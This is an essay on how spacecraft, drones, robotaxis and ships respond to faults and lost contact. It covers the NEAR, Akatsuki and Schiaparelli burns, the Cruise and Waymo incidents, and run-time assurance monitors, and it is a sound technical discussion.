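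If the engine failed to start or stopped early, the team had to detect this quickly and correctly. Five separate measurements showed whether the engine was running, and the team would act only if at least four indicated that it was not. If each measurement is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least four wrongly show a stopped engine is about 1 in 20 million. The chance of missing an engine that has stopped, because two or more measurements are wrong, is about 1 in 1,000. This strong bias towards assuming the engine is running is justified, because interrupting a good burn would be disastrous, whereas a team that misses a stopped engine can check again a few seconds later. However, a fault in the radio link or the display could make all five measurements wrong at once, and the 1 in 20 million figure does not account for that.

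Once four measurements agreed, the team was to try the burn again without diagnosing the cause. Only five failures could plausibly have stopped the burn, so the team would apply the remedies for all of them in turn: stop the command sequence, reset a circuit breaker, restart the unit that drives the valves, switch to a spare coil, and run the burn again. This would have taken a few minutes, a delay the mission could survive.

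None of it was needed, because the burn went as planned. Rehearsals, including one that lasted four days, showed that the staff could carry out the procedures, but the procedures were never tested in flight.

### Cassini at Saturn

Cassini's braking burn at Saturn on 1 July 2004 lasted about 96 minutes. Signals took 84 minutes each way, so a response from Earth to a fault in the first minute would have arrived more than an hour after the engine stopped. If Cassini's engineers had turned off the software's fault responses and left repairs to people, as LADEE's team did, the craft would have had no protection during the burn.

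Cassini therefore needed software that could repair faults during the burn. It also carried more spares than LADEE, including a second main computer and a second main engine. LADEE's designers had accepted the risk of flying without a full set of spares, so its software could often do little except enter safe mode. During a critical event, a fault response is worth keeping on if it can switch to a working engine, but worth turning off if it can only put the spacecraft into safe mode.

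According to Morgan, a repair runs alongside the critical sequence if neither the fault nor its remedy affects the stored commands. NASA's handbook notes that a craft with several computers may ignore one that fails during a critical event, while a craft with only one may have to reboot it and lose the time that takes.

JPL's designs assume, at a minimum, that faults occur one at a time and that the response to each finishes before the next fault occurs. This keeps the software simple enough to test, but a violent engine failure or similar event can cause several faults at once, and the spacecraft may then carry out its repairs correctly and still fail.

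### Two burns that software stopped

In December 1998 NASA's NEAR probe was due to begin a series of burns to match speed with the asteroid Eros and enter orbit around it. The first was to last 15 minutes, but the software shut the engine down a fraction of a second after ignition. According to the review board's report, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), it did so because the probe had registered a sideways acceleration of probably more than 0.15 metres per second squared, above the limit of 0.10.

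The engine was working normally. It always gave a jolt when it started, and the probe's flexible structure passed the jolt on to the sensors. Engineers had seen this in 1997, the only other time they had used the engine in flight, but *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* (Santo, 2002) reports that they took it for a measurement error. The probe had stayed below the limit in 1997 only because it was 10% heavier then.

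Continuing would clearly have been better. The software reacted to the average of four readings, which cover 0.04 seconds. If it had waited a second, even a real sideways push of this strength would have changed the probe's velocity by only 0.15 metres per second, in a burn meant to add 650. The review board concluded that the software should have ignored the sensors briefly at ignition, or at least used a higher limit.

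The abort need not have done much harm, however, because controllers had already stored commands for a second attempt the next day. The list of commands for an aborted burn caused more damage because it lacked the one that returned control of the probe's orientation from its thrusters to its reaction wheels, which turn a craft without using propellant. NEAR lost its orientation, and radio contact ended 37 seconds after the abort. When controllers heard from it again 27 hours later, it had fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. Even after more than 128 simulations, the board could not fully explain why the probe had taken so long to recover.

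NEAR photographed Eros as it flew past, made a replacement burn on 3 January 1999 and reached orbit 13 months late, with no fuel to spare. According to Hoffman and colleagues, it could probably have entered orbit in January 1999 if the missing command had been included. A sensitive limit is reasonable only if an abort is nearly harmless, and nobody had checked that it was. Operators had tested the burn commands on their best simulator, but only for a successful burn. When the investigators later simulated an abort, the error caused problems every time.

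Akatsuki, a Japanese probe, tried to enter orbit around Venus on 7 December 2010. Its engine had to run for at least 9 minutes and 20 seconds, according to a newspaper report quoted in The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update, a day after the failure to enter orbit*. The update's timeline shows fuel-tank pressure and the probe's acceleration falling slowly from the start. After 152 seconds the acceleration dropped sharply and the probe swung about 42 degrees off balance. Six seconds later the software switched to a different method of controlling the probe's orientation and shut a valve, which stopped the engine.

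Unlike NEAR, Akatsuki had a real fault. *Return to Venus of the Japanese Venus Climate Orbiter AKATSUKI* (2017) traces it to a valve between the fuel tank and the helium tank that pressurized it. Salt had formed in the valve and blocked it. The engine then overheated, and its throat, the narrow part the exhaust passes through, broke. Ground tests of a damaged engine reproduced the loss of thrust and the strong sideways force.

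To enter orbit around Venus, Akatsuki would have needed almost seven more minutes of thrust from a broken engine that was pushing it sideways. Continuing would probably have wasted the propellant without getting the probe into orbit. Stopping left Akatsuki in orbit around the Sun with its small thrusters intact. Five years later to the day, it reached Venus again. It fired those thrusters for about 20 minutes and entered orbit, as *Venus cloud morphology and motions from ground-based images* (2016) records. Each orbit took 10.5 days, instead of the planned 30 hours or so.

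This decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because in 2010 nobody could be sure that the thrusters would still work after five more years close to the Sun. Unlike with NEAR, though, there was a good reason for the software to stop, since the probe was already well off its intended direction and its thrust had collapsed. LADEE's setting of 180 degrees would have let such a burn go on until a person intervened.

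A fault should therefore stop a critical event only if it prevents the event from succeeding, or if continuing would destroy a craft that could try again later. A broken engine can meet that test, but a warm battery, a failed instrument or a single strange reading does not. Where a sensor error could cancel a critical sequence, JPL requires independent detections to agree before the response can begin. A second check on whether NEAR was really turning could have served this purpose.

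### Stopping a burn without entering safe mode

NEAR's worst trouble began with its change to safe mode, so a way to stop an engine without affecting the rest of the craft would help. Controllers of Sentinel-1B, a European radar satellite, developed one in 2023. The satellite's radar had lost power, and they were lowering its orbit so that it would fall into the atmosphere within 25 years. They used four small thrusters that wore out unevenly, so each burn also tended to turn the satellite. In July 2023 this turning triggered safe mode.

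Safe mode can leave a satellite near Earth unable to avoid a collision, a serious drawback that a probe in deep space does not face. Sentinel-1B could not manoeuvre in safe mode, and returning it to normal operation typically took a full working day.

*Expect the best, plan for the worst* (Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell, 2025) describes the remedy, a second set of limits that controllers added inside the ones that trigger safe mode.

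| Measurement | Limit for stopping the burn | Limit for safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a reaction wheel | 250 radians per second | 385 radians per second |
| Error in direction | 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) | 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) |
| Rate of change of that error | 0.001 radians per second | 0.01 radians per second |

If the satellite crosses an inner limit, the software stops the thrusters, blocks any burns remaining in its stored commands and turns the thruster system off. The satellite keeps its orientation and can still manoeuvre if controllers command it to. If this response fails, crossing an outer limit still triggers safe mode.

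The first version of the inner limits covered only wheel speed. In a simulation with one dead thruster, the satellite went into safe mode before any wheel was fast enough to trigger the new response. Limits on direction set at a half and a fifth of the safe-mode values also triggered the response too late. Limits at a tenth worked when any one thruster failed, and normal burns still reached only about a third of the direction limit.

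Between October and December 2023 the new response stopped four burns, and the satellite stayed out of safe mode each time. One engineer could handle the recovery during a single radio contact, whereas a return from safe mode needed at least four people. The sample is small, and the same kind of error in direction triggered all four stops, but the results agree closely with the simulations.

The method suits burns that can stop at any point. Sentinel-1B lowered its orbit in many short steps, so it could make up a lost step later. A spacecraft cannot make up a capture burn later, so a gentle stop would lose the mission just as safe mode would, unless the software also restarted the engine. Sintes Arroyo and colleagues note that controllers can turn off the inner limits for a collision-avoidance burn, because stopping early is then the greater danger.

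### Irreversible steps based on false data

On 19 October 2016 the European lander Schiaparelli entered the atmosphere of Mars and opened its parachute. The lander then swung so violently that the sensor measuring its rotation reached the top of its range for about a second. The software treated the maximum reading as a steady rotation and calculated that the lander had turned about 165 degrees, which would have left it almost upside down.

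The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this slanting distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 5 kilometres would give an altitude of −4.8 kilometres. The software calculated that the lander had reached the ground, released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters for about three seconds and shut them down. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the surface at roughly 540 kilometres per hour.

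ESA's inquiry found that the software did not check whether the altitude was plausible. A simple test would have rejected any altitude below the ground, but the lander could not enter safe mode and wait for advice, so it would also have needed a fallback estimate. The radar distance alone would have given a usable one, since an object hanging from a parachute is upright most of the time.

Rejecting odd readings has its own risks. In April 2023 a lander built by the Japanese company ispace flew over the rim of a lunar crater, and its measured altitude jumped by about 3 kilometres. The software classified the correct reading as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. When the software calculated that the lander had reached the surface, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It then ran out of fuel and fell.

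The company's next lander, Resilience, crashed in June 2025 after its laser rangefinder began giving valid distances later than planned. By then the lander was too low and too fast to brake in time. A plausibility check cannot help when there is no reading to check. Designers can instead set a deadline for the first valid reading, early enough that the lander still has an alternative if none arrives, such as braking early based on a cautious estimate. Braking early uses more fuel, so the lander must have fuel to spare for this option.

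Landing software should require stronger evidence for releasing a parachute than for most other steps, because the release cannot be undone. Delay is also dangerous, so the software cannot require certainty. It could require two estimates that do not rely on the same sensor, such as radar distance and time since the parachute opened. On Schiaparelli, a timer alone would have shown that it was far too early for the lander to have reached the ground.

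### Before and after the point of no return

NASA's Juno probe entered orbit around Jupiter in July 2016, and controllers planned another engine burn that October to shorten its orbit from 53 days to 14. During preparations, two helium valves took several minutes to open instead of seconds. Controllers postponed the burn while they studied the fault, then cancelled it in February 2017 and left Juno in the 53-day orbit.

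The decision slowed the mission but sacrificed little science, because Juno makes its most important measurements on close passes over the planet, which both orbits provide. Completing 32 passes would have taken about 15 months on the shorter orbit, compared with more than four and a half years on the longer one. A faulty burn could have left Juno in a worse orbit than either, with no way to correct it.

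A blocked helium valve had ruined Akatsuki's engine, so the concern was reasonable. But if Juno's valves had been slow to open just before the capture burn in July, controllers should have gone ahead, because without that burn the probe would have flown past Jupiter. Under the abort inequality, the same fault justified stopping in October but not in July, because by October Juno already had an orbit worth keeping.

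The purpose of checks changes accordingly.

| What happens | Response while the craft can still wait | Response once it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives a strange reading | Postpone the step and test the sensor | Continue unless independent readings agree |
| A spare part fails | Find out why before starting | Continue with the main part |
| The computer reboots | Enter safe mode | Restore the direction and resume |
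| The engine stops | Find the cause | Apply every likely remedy and restart |

Resuming a burn after a reboot is more complicated than the table shows. If the engine has run for half the planned time, restarting the burn from the beginning would slow the craft far too much, so the software needs a record of the speed already lost, in memory that survives the reboot. But NASA's rule for repeated restarts is to trust stored information less each time, because it may be corrupt. A reasonable compromise is to use the record after the first reboot and, if the computer fails again, to calculate the remaining burn from fresh measurements. LADEE's team could avoid part of this difficulty by having people on Earth give the order to fire, but a probe at Saturn has to handle it on board.

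A craft falling towards a planet passes the point of no return before its engine starts, because not firing the engine is also irreversible. Any check that might lead controllers to choose another course has to happen while the craft can still take it, which may mean testing valves and spare engines weeks before arrival.

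## Drones, driverless cars and ships: what they do when contact is lost

Unlike a spacecraft in safe mode, a drone, car or ship that loses contact usually has people nearby who do not know anything is wrong and have to guess what it will do next. Its fallback therefore has to work for them as well as for the machine.

### A delivery drone with its line out

DroneUp, an American company, developed delivery drones that hover and lower a parcel on a line from a winch. If contact is lost during the drop, the drone cannot simply fly home, because the hanging line could catch on a tree or a power cable. Lamprecht's *Link Loss (LTE)*, a draft page from an archived manual, describes how the on-board software handles this, though the company's current procedure may differ.

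| Time since contact failed | What the drone does | What it finishes or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 45 seconds | Waits for contact to return | Nothing yet |
| 45 seconds, winch locked | Flies home | Gives up any delivery it has not made |
| 45 to 75 seconds, winch not locked | Waits for the winch to finish | Finishes the delivery |
| 75 to 105 seconds, winch still not locked | Orders the winch to pull the line in | Gives up the delivery if the parcel is still attached |
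| 105 seconds, winch still not locked | Orders the winch to unspool the line, then flies home | Gives up the line to save the drone |

The drone gives up the least valuable things first, starting with some time, then the delivery, and finally the line. Lamprecht does not explain why the drone unspools the line as a last step. Presumably a line that runs freely off the drum will detach if it snags, whereas a jammed one could pull the drone down.

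The delivery between 45 and 75 seconds is the questionable step, because the pilot can no longer see the yard and a child may have run up to the parcel. If the parcel is almost on the ground, finishing is probably the safest choice. If it is 20 metres up, pulling it in would be better. A sensor measuring how much line is out could distinguish these cases, but the procedure uses only the clock and the winch lock.

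A separate rule applies when the flight controller loses contact with the drone's other computer. The controller starts the return flight after five seconds. Lamprecht mentions no winch check for this case, so a loose connector during a drop might send the drone home with its line hanging.

When contact returns, the pilot pauses the drone, orders it home and confirms the order in a second window, instead of letting it resume the delivery. This abandons some deliveries the drone could have completed, but the pilot doesn't have to judge within seconds whether the yard is still clear.

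If the drone also loses satellite navigation, it cannot find its way home. According to Lamprecht, in *Dual Loss of Navigation Systems and Link*, it lands at once, drifting with the wind as it descends. From 60 metres, at a descent speed of 2 metres per second, a wind of 5 metres per second could carry it 150 metres sideways. A parachute opens if a collision destabilises the drone too much. Lamprecht lists electromagnetic interference as a possible cause, so a single jammer could force the drone to land on whatever is downwind.

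### Return, loiter, land or continue

DroneUp's procedure combines three of the four usual responses to a lost link. Each response has its own hazard and requires other people to keep clear of a different place.

| Response | Main hazard | What others must keep clear of |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The route back may be blocked or too long for the battery | The whole route home |
| Loiter | It uses up the charge needed for everything else | One small area of the sky |
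| Land | Somebody may be underneath | The ground below and downwind |
| Continue | Nobody can tell the drone that the destination has closed | The planned route and the destination |

Returning home is the most common response for small drones that lose contact, but designers tend to assume the flight back will be like the flight out. A drone 6 kilometres from home with 12 minutes of charge, flying at 15 metres per second, would get back in under 7 minutes in still air. Against a headwind of 7 metres per second, it would need 12 and a half minutes, so it would come down 240 metres short, at an unplanned spot. Before turning round, the drone should check whether it has enough charge to get home against the wind, and land at a prepared site if it doesn't.

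Conditions along the route can also change while the drone is away. Nagarajan and colleagues imagine a cargo drone that crosses a motorway between two regional airports. After an accident on the motorway, rescue helicopters arrive and the drone has to stay clear of them. It would receive this information over a working link, but if it lost the link after crossing, a simple return rule would send it back into the same airspace.

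Continuing the flight after losing contact is sometimes the best choice. If the drone has nearly reached an airport where people expect it, the remaining flight is short and they have already made room for it. In Nagarajan and colleagues' offshore example, however, the drone needs the wind farm operator's permission before it crosses the farm's boundary, and flies waiting laps if the turbine is not ready. Without a link it can't get that permission, so it has to turn back at the boundary even if it is working perfectly.

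A drone that circles in place is easy for others to avoid, so circling is a good first step, provided the drone leaves at a fixed time with enough charge to get home.

### The helicopter that flew towards Washington

A machine programmed to return when it loses contact may fail to do so. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reports that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base if this happened, but it flew 23 miles north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. It was then about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

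The Fire Scout weighs up to 3,150 pounds (AVweb, *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*), so a crash in a suburb could have killed people. The operators needed about half an hour to regain control (IEEE Spectrum, *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*). They did it by switching to another ground control station, which suggests the helicopter's own receiver was still working.

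The Navy blamed a software fault and restricted flights by that type of aircraft. Accounts differ on whether the fault broke the link, kept the aircraft from returning, or did both. If it did both, the fault that made the fallback necessary also disabled it, which is a risk whenever the normal program and the fallback share code. Deliberately cutting the link during a test over an empty range can reveal a return procedure that never works, but may miss one that fails only when a particular software fault is also present.

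### Landing for a pilot who cannot

A crewed aircraft can lose contact with its operator if the pilot collapses. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, developed Autoland to land small aircraft when this happens. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. The software picks a suitable runway within reach, reports its plan to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands the aircraft, brakes and shuts the engines down.

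McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland only in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine.

FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the system started automatically after the pressure loss at 23,000 feet, and that the two pilots, who were conscious, left it on because conditions were complex. It landed them safely at an airport near Denver. It makes sense for the system to start without first checking whether the pilots have fainted, because at that height people without extra oxygen can lose their judgement within minutes and may not notice. A false alarm does little harm as long as a pilot who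 feels well can switch the system off.

This single case shows that Autoland can land an aircraft after a real failure. It is weaker evidence of how Autoland would perform on a flight where nobody could take over, because two trained pilots were watching. The radio announcement wrongly reported an incapacitated pilot, but it gave the runway and the time to landing, which controllers needed to move other aircraft out of the way.

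### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car has an easier fallback than an aircraft because it can stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. A Level 3 system may rely on a person in the car to take over when alerted, but a Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without help.

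A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, covers drivers who do not respond to a request to take over. The car waits at least ten seconds before it starts to slow down. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour needs about 160 metres and 9 seconds to stop. A driver close behind can respond to that, but a car stopped in a fast lane remains a hazard until somebody moves it.

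The standard's definition compares stopping with continuing but sets no minimum level of safety. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that it should set one. In his view, a car that waits for remote help in an active lane, in a way that no human driver would, arguably belongs at Level 3. The definition also mentions only the risk of a crash, which leaves out other harms, such as blocking an ambulance.

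A car can therefore make a mistake by moving when it should have stayed where it was, or by staying when it should have moved.

### Cruise: a car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. While doing so, the car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

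Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the lane, but in this case it caused the worst of the avoidable harm. The radio link did not contribute to this. The car began moving again within seconds, too soon for a remote worker to understand what had happened, so in practice it was out of contact.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, in part because regulators believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and updated it so that the cars would stay stopped after more kinds of collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

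The reason for the change is that a car that stays put unnecessarily only blocks a lane until somebody moves it, while moving it may kill a person underneath. After any collision that could have involved a pedestrian, the software should move the car only if it has positive evidence that nobody is under or beside it. Failing to detect anyone is weak evidence when the collision may have pushed the person out of the sensors' view.

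### Waymo: cars that waited for an answer

On the day of the Autoland landing, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes, and it waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals that day. The cars had few problems for the first few hours. In a later filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) says that requests rose far above the usual volume at about 5 p.m. and response times lengthened. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

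According to the filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that, under the regulator's definition, left a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for congestion and other ordinary causes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stops with cars, since the average car stopped about twice.

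A simple model shows how a backlog like this forms. Let *M* be the number of cars, *r* the number of requests per minute that each one makes while driving, and *C* the number of requests that the staff can answer per minute. Cars that are waiting make no new requests. If *Mr* is greater than *C*, the backlog therefore grows until the remaining cars ask no faster than the staff can answer, which leaves

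*W* = *M* − *C*/*r*

cars standing still. Suppose 400 cars each ask once every ten minutes and the staff can answer 30 requests a minute. Then 100 cars are waiting at any time, each for more than three minutes. If each car asked only once every 14 minutes, nobody would have to wait. A modest cut in the number of requests can remove the whole backlog, and a software update can make that cut across a fleet at once.

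The model is too optimistic in treating every car as free to leave once it gets its answer, since Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may release a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting for its answer. Smith suspects that the whole industry manages such queues poorly.

The city's account is less favourable than Waymo's. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 separate reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and firefighters had to move a third car so that more crews could reach the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, spending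 over two and a half hours on the calls in total. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

SFMTA acknowledges that it often cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage, and that its staff had more urgent work than keeping records. The total could therefore be too high because it includes problems the outage caused, or too low because some incidents went unrecorded. The individual delays are better evidence than the total because dispatchers recorded the times.

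Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service stops new trips, but hundreds of cars still have to find somewhere to park, so an operator who waits until the streets are gridlocked is too late to use this fallback.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. It would not disclose how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders cannot calculate how large an emergency it could handle.

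These changes address the cause of the backlog fairly directly. They would help much less if an earthquake also cut the mobile network, because a car with no link would wait for an answer that could not arrive. Requests for confirmation should therefore have a time limit, after which the car looks for a place to stop out of traffic without asking. In its filing, Waymo denied that the event raised any safety issue for the regulator to address. San Francisco asked the regulator to require emergency plans that expand with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The city has the better case, since Waymo designed its confirmation rule for an earlier, smaller fleet and changed it only after the backlog. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports wider calls for stricter rules as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox expand.

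### Apollo Go: a fleet that stopped at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

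The cause is uncertain. Police suspected an unspecified "system failure". A voice message in one car cited a network issue, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation. A communication breakdown could explain why so many cars stopped together, but so could a faulty update or a failed central server. Apollo Go's customer service said only that operations had resumed, and early reports mention no changes to the cars.

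Police reported no injuries. ForkLog's *Apollo Go Robotaxi Malfunction Leads to Road Accidents* quotes a journalist's post saying that the stops caused crashes on highways and left some passengers stuck for over an hour. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Those who stayed inside were safe only if the drivers behind them saw the stopped car in time.

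If a lost link did stop these cars, then they all depended on one service and were designed to respond the same way when it failed. Stopping in lane may be tolerable when one car does it in ten thousand trips. When a hundred cars do it together, they block each other and the recovery crews, and tie up the customer line. Designers usually judge a fallback by its effect on one machine, but for a fleet they also need to consider what happens if every machine uses it at once.

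A car that can still detect the road can drive to the kerb without a communications link. The cars could also have started their fallbacks at slightly different times, or finished their current trips and then parked. Any of these would have been safer than stopping in a traffic lane, provided the failure had left their steering and sensors working.

### Ships

A large cargo ship may need several kilometres to stop, and wind and current then move it. Suppose it drifts at 3 kilometres per hour towards rocks 15 kilometres away. Drifting is then a safe state for five hours, which is enough if a tug can arrive in three hours. In a narrow channel, the same ship might have ten minutes. Anchoring can hold a ship in place, but the water must be fairly shallow and clear of cables and pipelines.

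The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships that covers loss of contact. In its drafts, a ship has an *operational envelope*, the conditions in which its designers have shown that it can operate. If the ship can no longer stay inside the envelope, for example because the remote control centre has lost contact, it must enter a *fallback state* that the designers prepared beforehand. This might mean holding position, anchoring or proceeding slowly to a waiting area. The right state depends on the waters, which change during a voyage, so a ship needs more than one.

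The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in January 2032. A voluntary code binds a ship only if the ship's country of registration applies it, so for some years the rules on fallback will largely depend on national authorities.

Under the international collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre because of some exceptional circumstance shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day, and vessels under power must keep out of its way. An autonomous ship that has lost its link but can still steer does not clearly qualify. If it shows the lights anyway, other crews will give way to a ship that could have avoided them, which is inconvenient but safe. If it shows nothing, they will expect it to follow the ordinary rules and may radio it to agree on a manoeuvre. The lights would be the better choice whenever the ship's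 software cannot answer such a call.

### American and European rules for drones

Part 107, the American rule for small drones, requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft if control is lost for any reason. It does not prescribe a specific response to a lost link. The pilot must also keep the drone in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver.

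In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond visual range. A presidential order had called for a final version in early 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need individual approval, and the FAA judges their lost-link procedures case by case. This suits a new technology because the agency can compare different procedures, but two drones over the same suburb may respond differently to the same outage.

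European law requires most small drones sold for use near people or at a distance from them to have a "reliable and predictable" way to recover a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people on the ground and in the air. Flights beyond visual range generally need authorisation, for which the operator carries out a risk assessment.

The usual European method of risk assessment surrounds the planned route with a *contingency volume*, extra airspace in which the drone may carry out its fallback. It adds a buffer on the ground outside that volume in case the fallback fails. A common rule of thumb is that the buffer should be at least as wide as the drone's flight height, so a drone at 100 metres needs at least 100 metres of buffer. The operator can choose almost any fallback that fits inside the contingency volume. This limits where a drone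 may go after losing contact, even if nobody outside the company knows what it will do there.

### What makes a fallback predictable

Crewed aviation has long had a rule for lost radio contact. Under American rules, a pilot whose radio fails in cloud keeps to the route that controllers last assigned or told the pilot to expect, at an altitude fixed by a set formula. Controllers know the same rule, so they can work out where the aircraft is going and move others out of its way. The rule may not give that aircraft the best route, but it works because everyone can apply it without talking to each other.

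Drones can use the same principle if the operator shares the procedure before the flight. Suppose a drone always circles for five minutes after losing contact and then flies home at 15 metres per second. If it is 6 kilometres from home when the link fails, a controller can expect it back about 11 minutes and 40 seconds later, depending on the wind. Uncrewed aircraft can also transmit transponder code 7400, which marks a lost link on the controller's display.

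Giving a drone more flexibility makes it less predictable. Nagarajan and colleagues want drones to reassess their whole mission on board instead of following preset responses. A drone that can choose among five landing sites will probably choose a better one, but controllers who cannot hear from it have to keep all five clear. Autoland avoids most of this problem by broadcasting its choice. A machine should therefore have wide discretion only while it can still broadcast its decisions to people nearby, and should follow the published rule if its transmitter may have failed too.

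A signal also has to give people the information they need. Waymo's stationary cars had their hazard lights on, which warned other drivers but did not show whether a car would move in ten seconds or needed a tow truck. According to SFMTA, a firefighter who meets such a car first tries hand signals, then speaks to the company through a microphone on the outside of the car. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that the firefighter can drive it away. This sequence depends on a working link and on somebody answering. A physical control that trained crews could use without calling anyone would work in a blackout, though it would need protection against thieves.

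People also need to be able to rely on the machine to keep doing what it last did. A car that stops, creeps forward and stops again is harder to walk around than one that stays where it is. A machine that has entered a fallback should stay in it unless that becomes dangerous, and should pause and signal before it moves again. After a collision, the pause also gives bystanders time to shout that somebody is under the car, though this only helps if the car has a microphone and software that keeps it from moving when they shout.

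## Independent safeguards on board

A fallback that shares software with the rest of the mission can fail along with it, as the Fire Scout's return procedure may have done. An operator in contact could notice the mistake and overrule the machine, but when contact is lost, only another component on board can do this. A *run-time monitor* is a simple, independent component that checks the main controller and can override it. It has far less judgement than a person, but it reacts within a fraction of a second and needs no link to the operator.

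### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers call the general method *run-time assurance*. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, which works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would lead.
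3. If the machine would remain able to stay within its limits, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller.

The designers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup thoroughly, but can hold the main controller to a lower standard. This matters because testing alone cannot prove that a complex controller is safe. Civil aviation expects the worst failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion test hours without a failure. A backup that only brakes or climbs, however, may be simple enough for a mathematical proof. The designers can also update the main controller without repeating that proof.

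*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777. A secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 runs alongside the complex main controller and keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM, was the first standard for run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft. It allows several backups side by side, for example one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. Two backups may require opposite manoeuvres. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace to avoid a hill. A single program that accounts for both dangers could find a better route, but would take longer to develop and cost more.

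Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job. Every monitor adds parts that can fail and gives an attacker another target.

### When the monitor has to act

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching condition as a short formula. In slightly different notation, it is

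*u* = *u*(main) if *x*′ is in *C*, and *u* = *u*(backup) otherwise

where *u* is the command that reaches the machine, *x*′ is the state that the main controller's command would produce one step later, and *C* is the set of safe states. A state belongs to *C* only if the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside *C*.

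For a machine that can brake, *C* is easy to calculate. Let *v* be its speed, *b* its braking deceleration and *τ* the total delay before the brakes work. The monitor must take over when the distance to the obstacle falls below

*vτ* + *v*² / 2*b*

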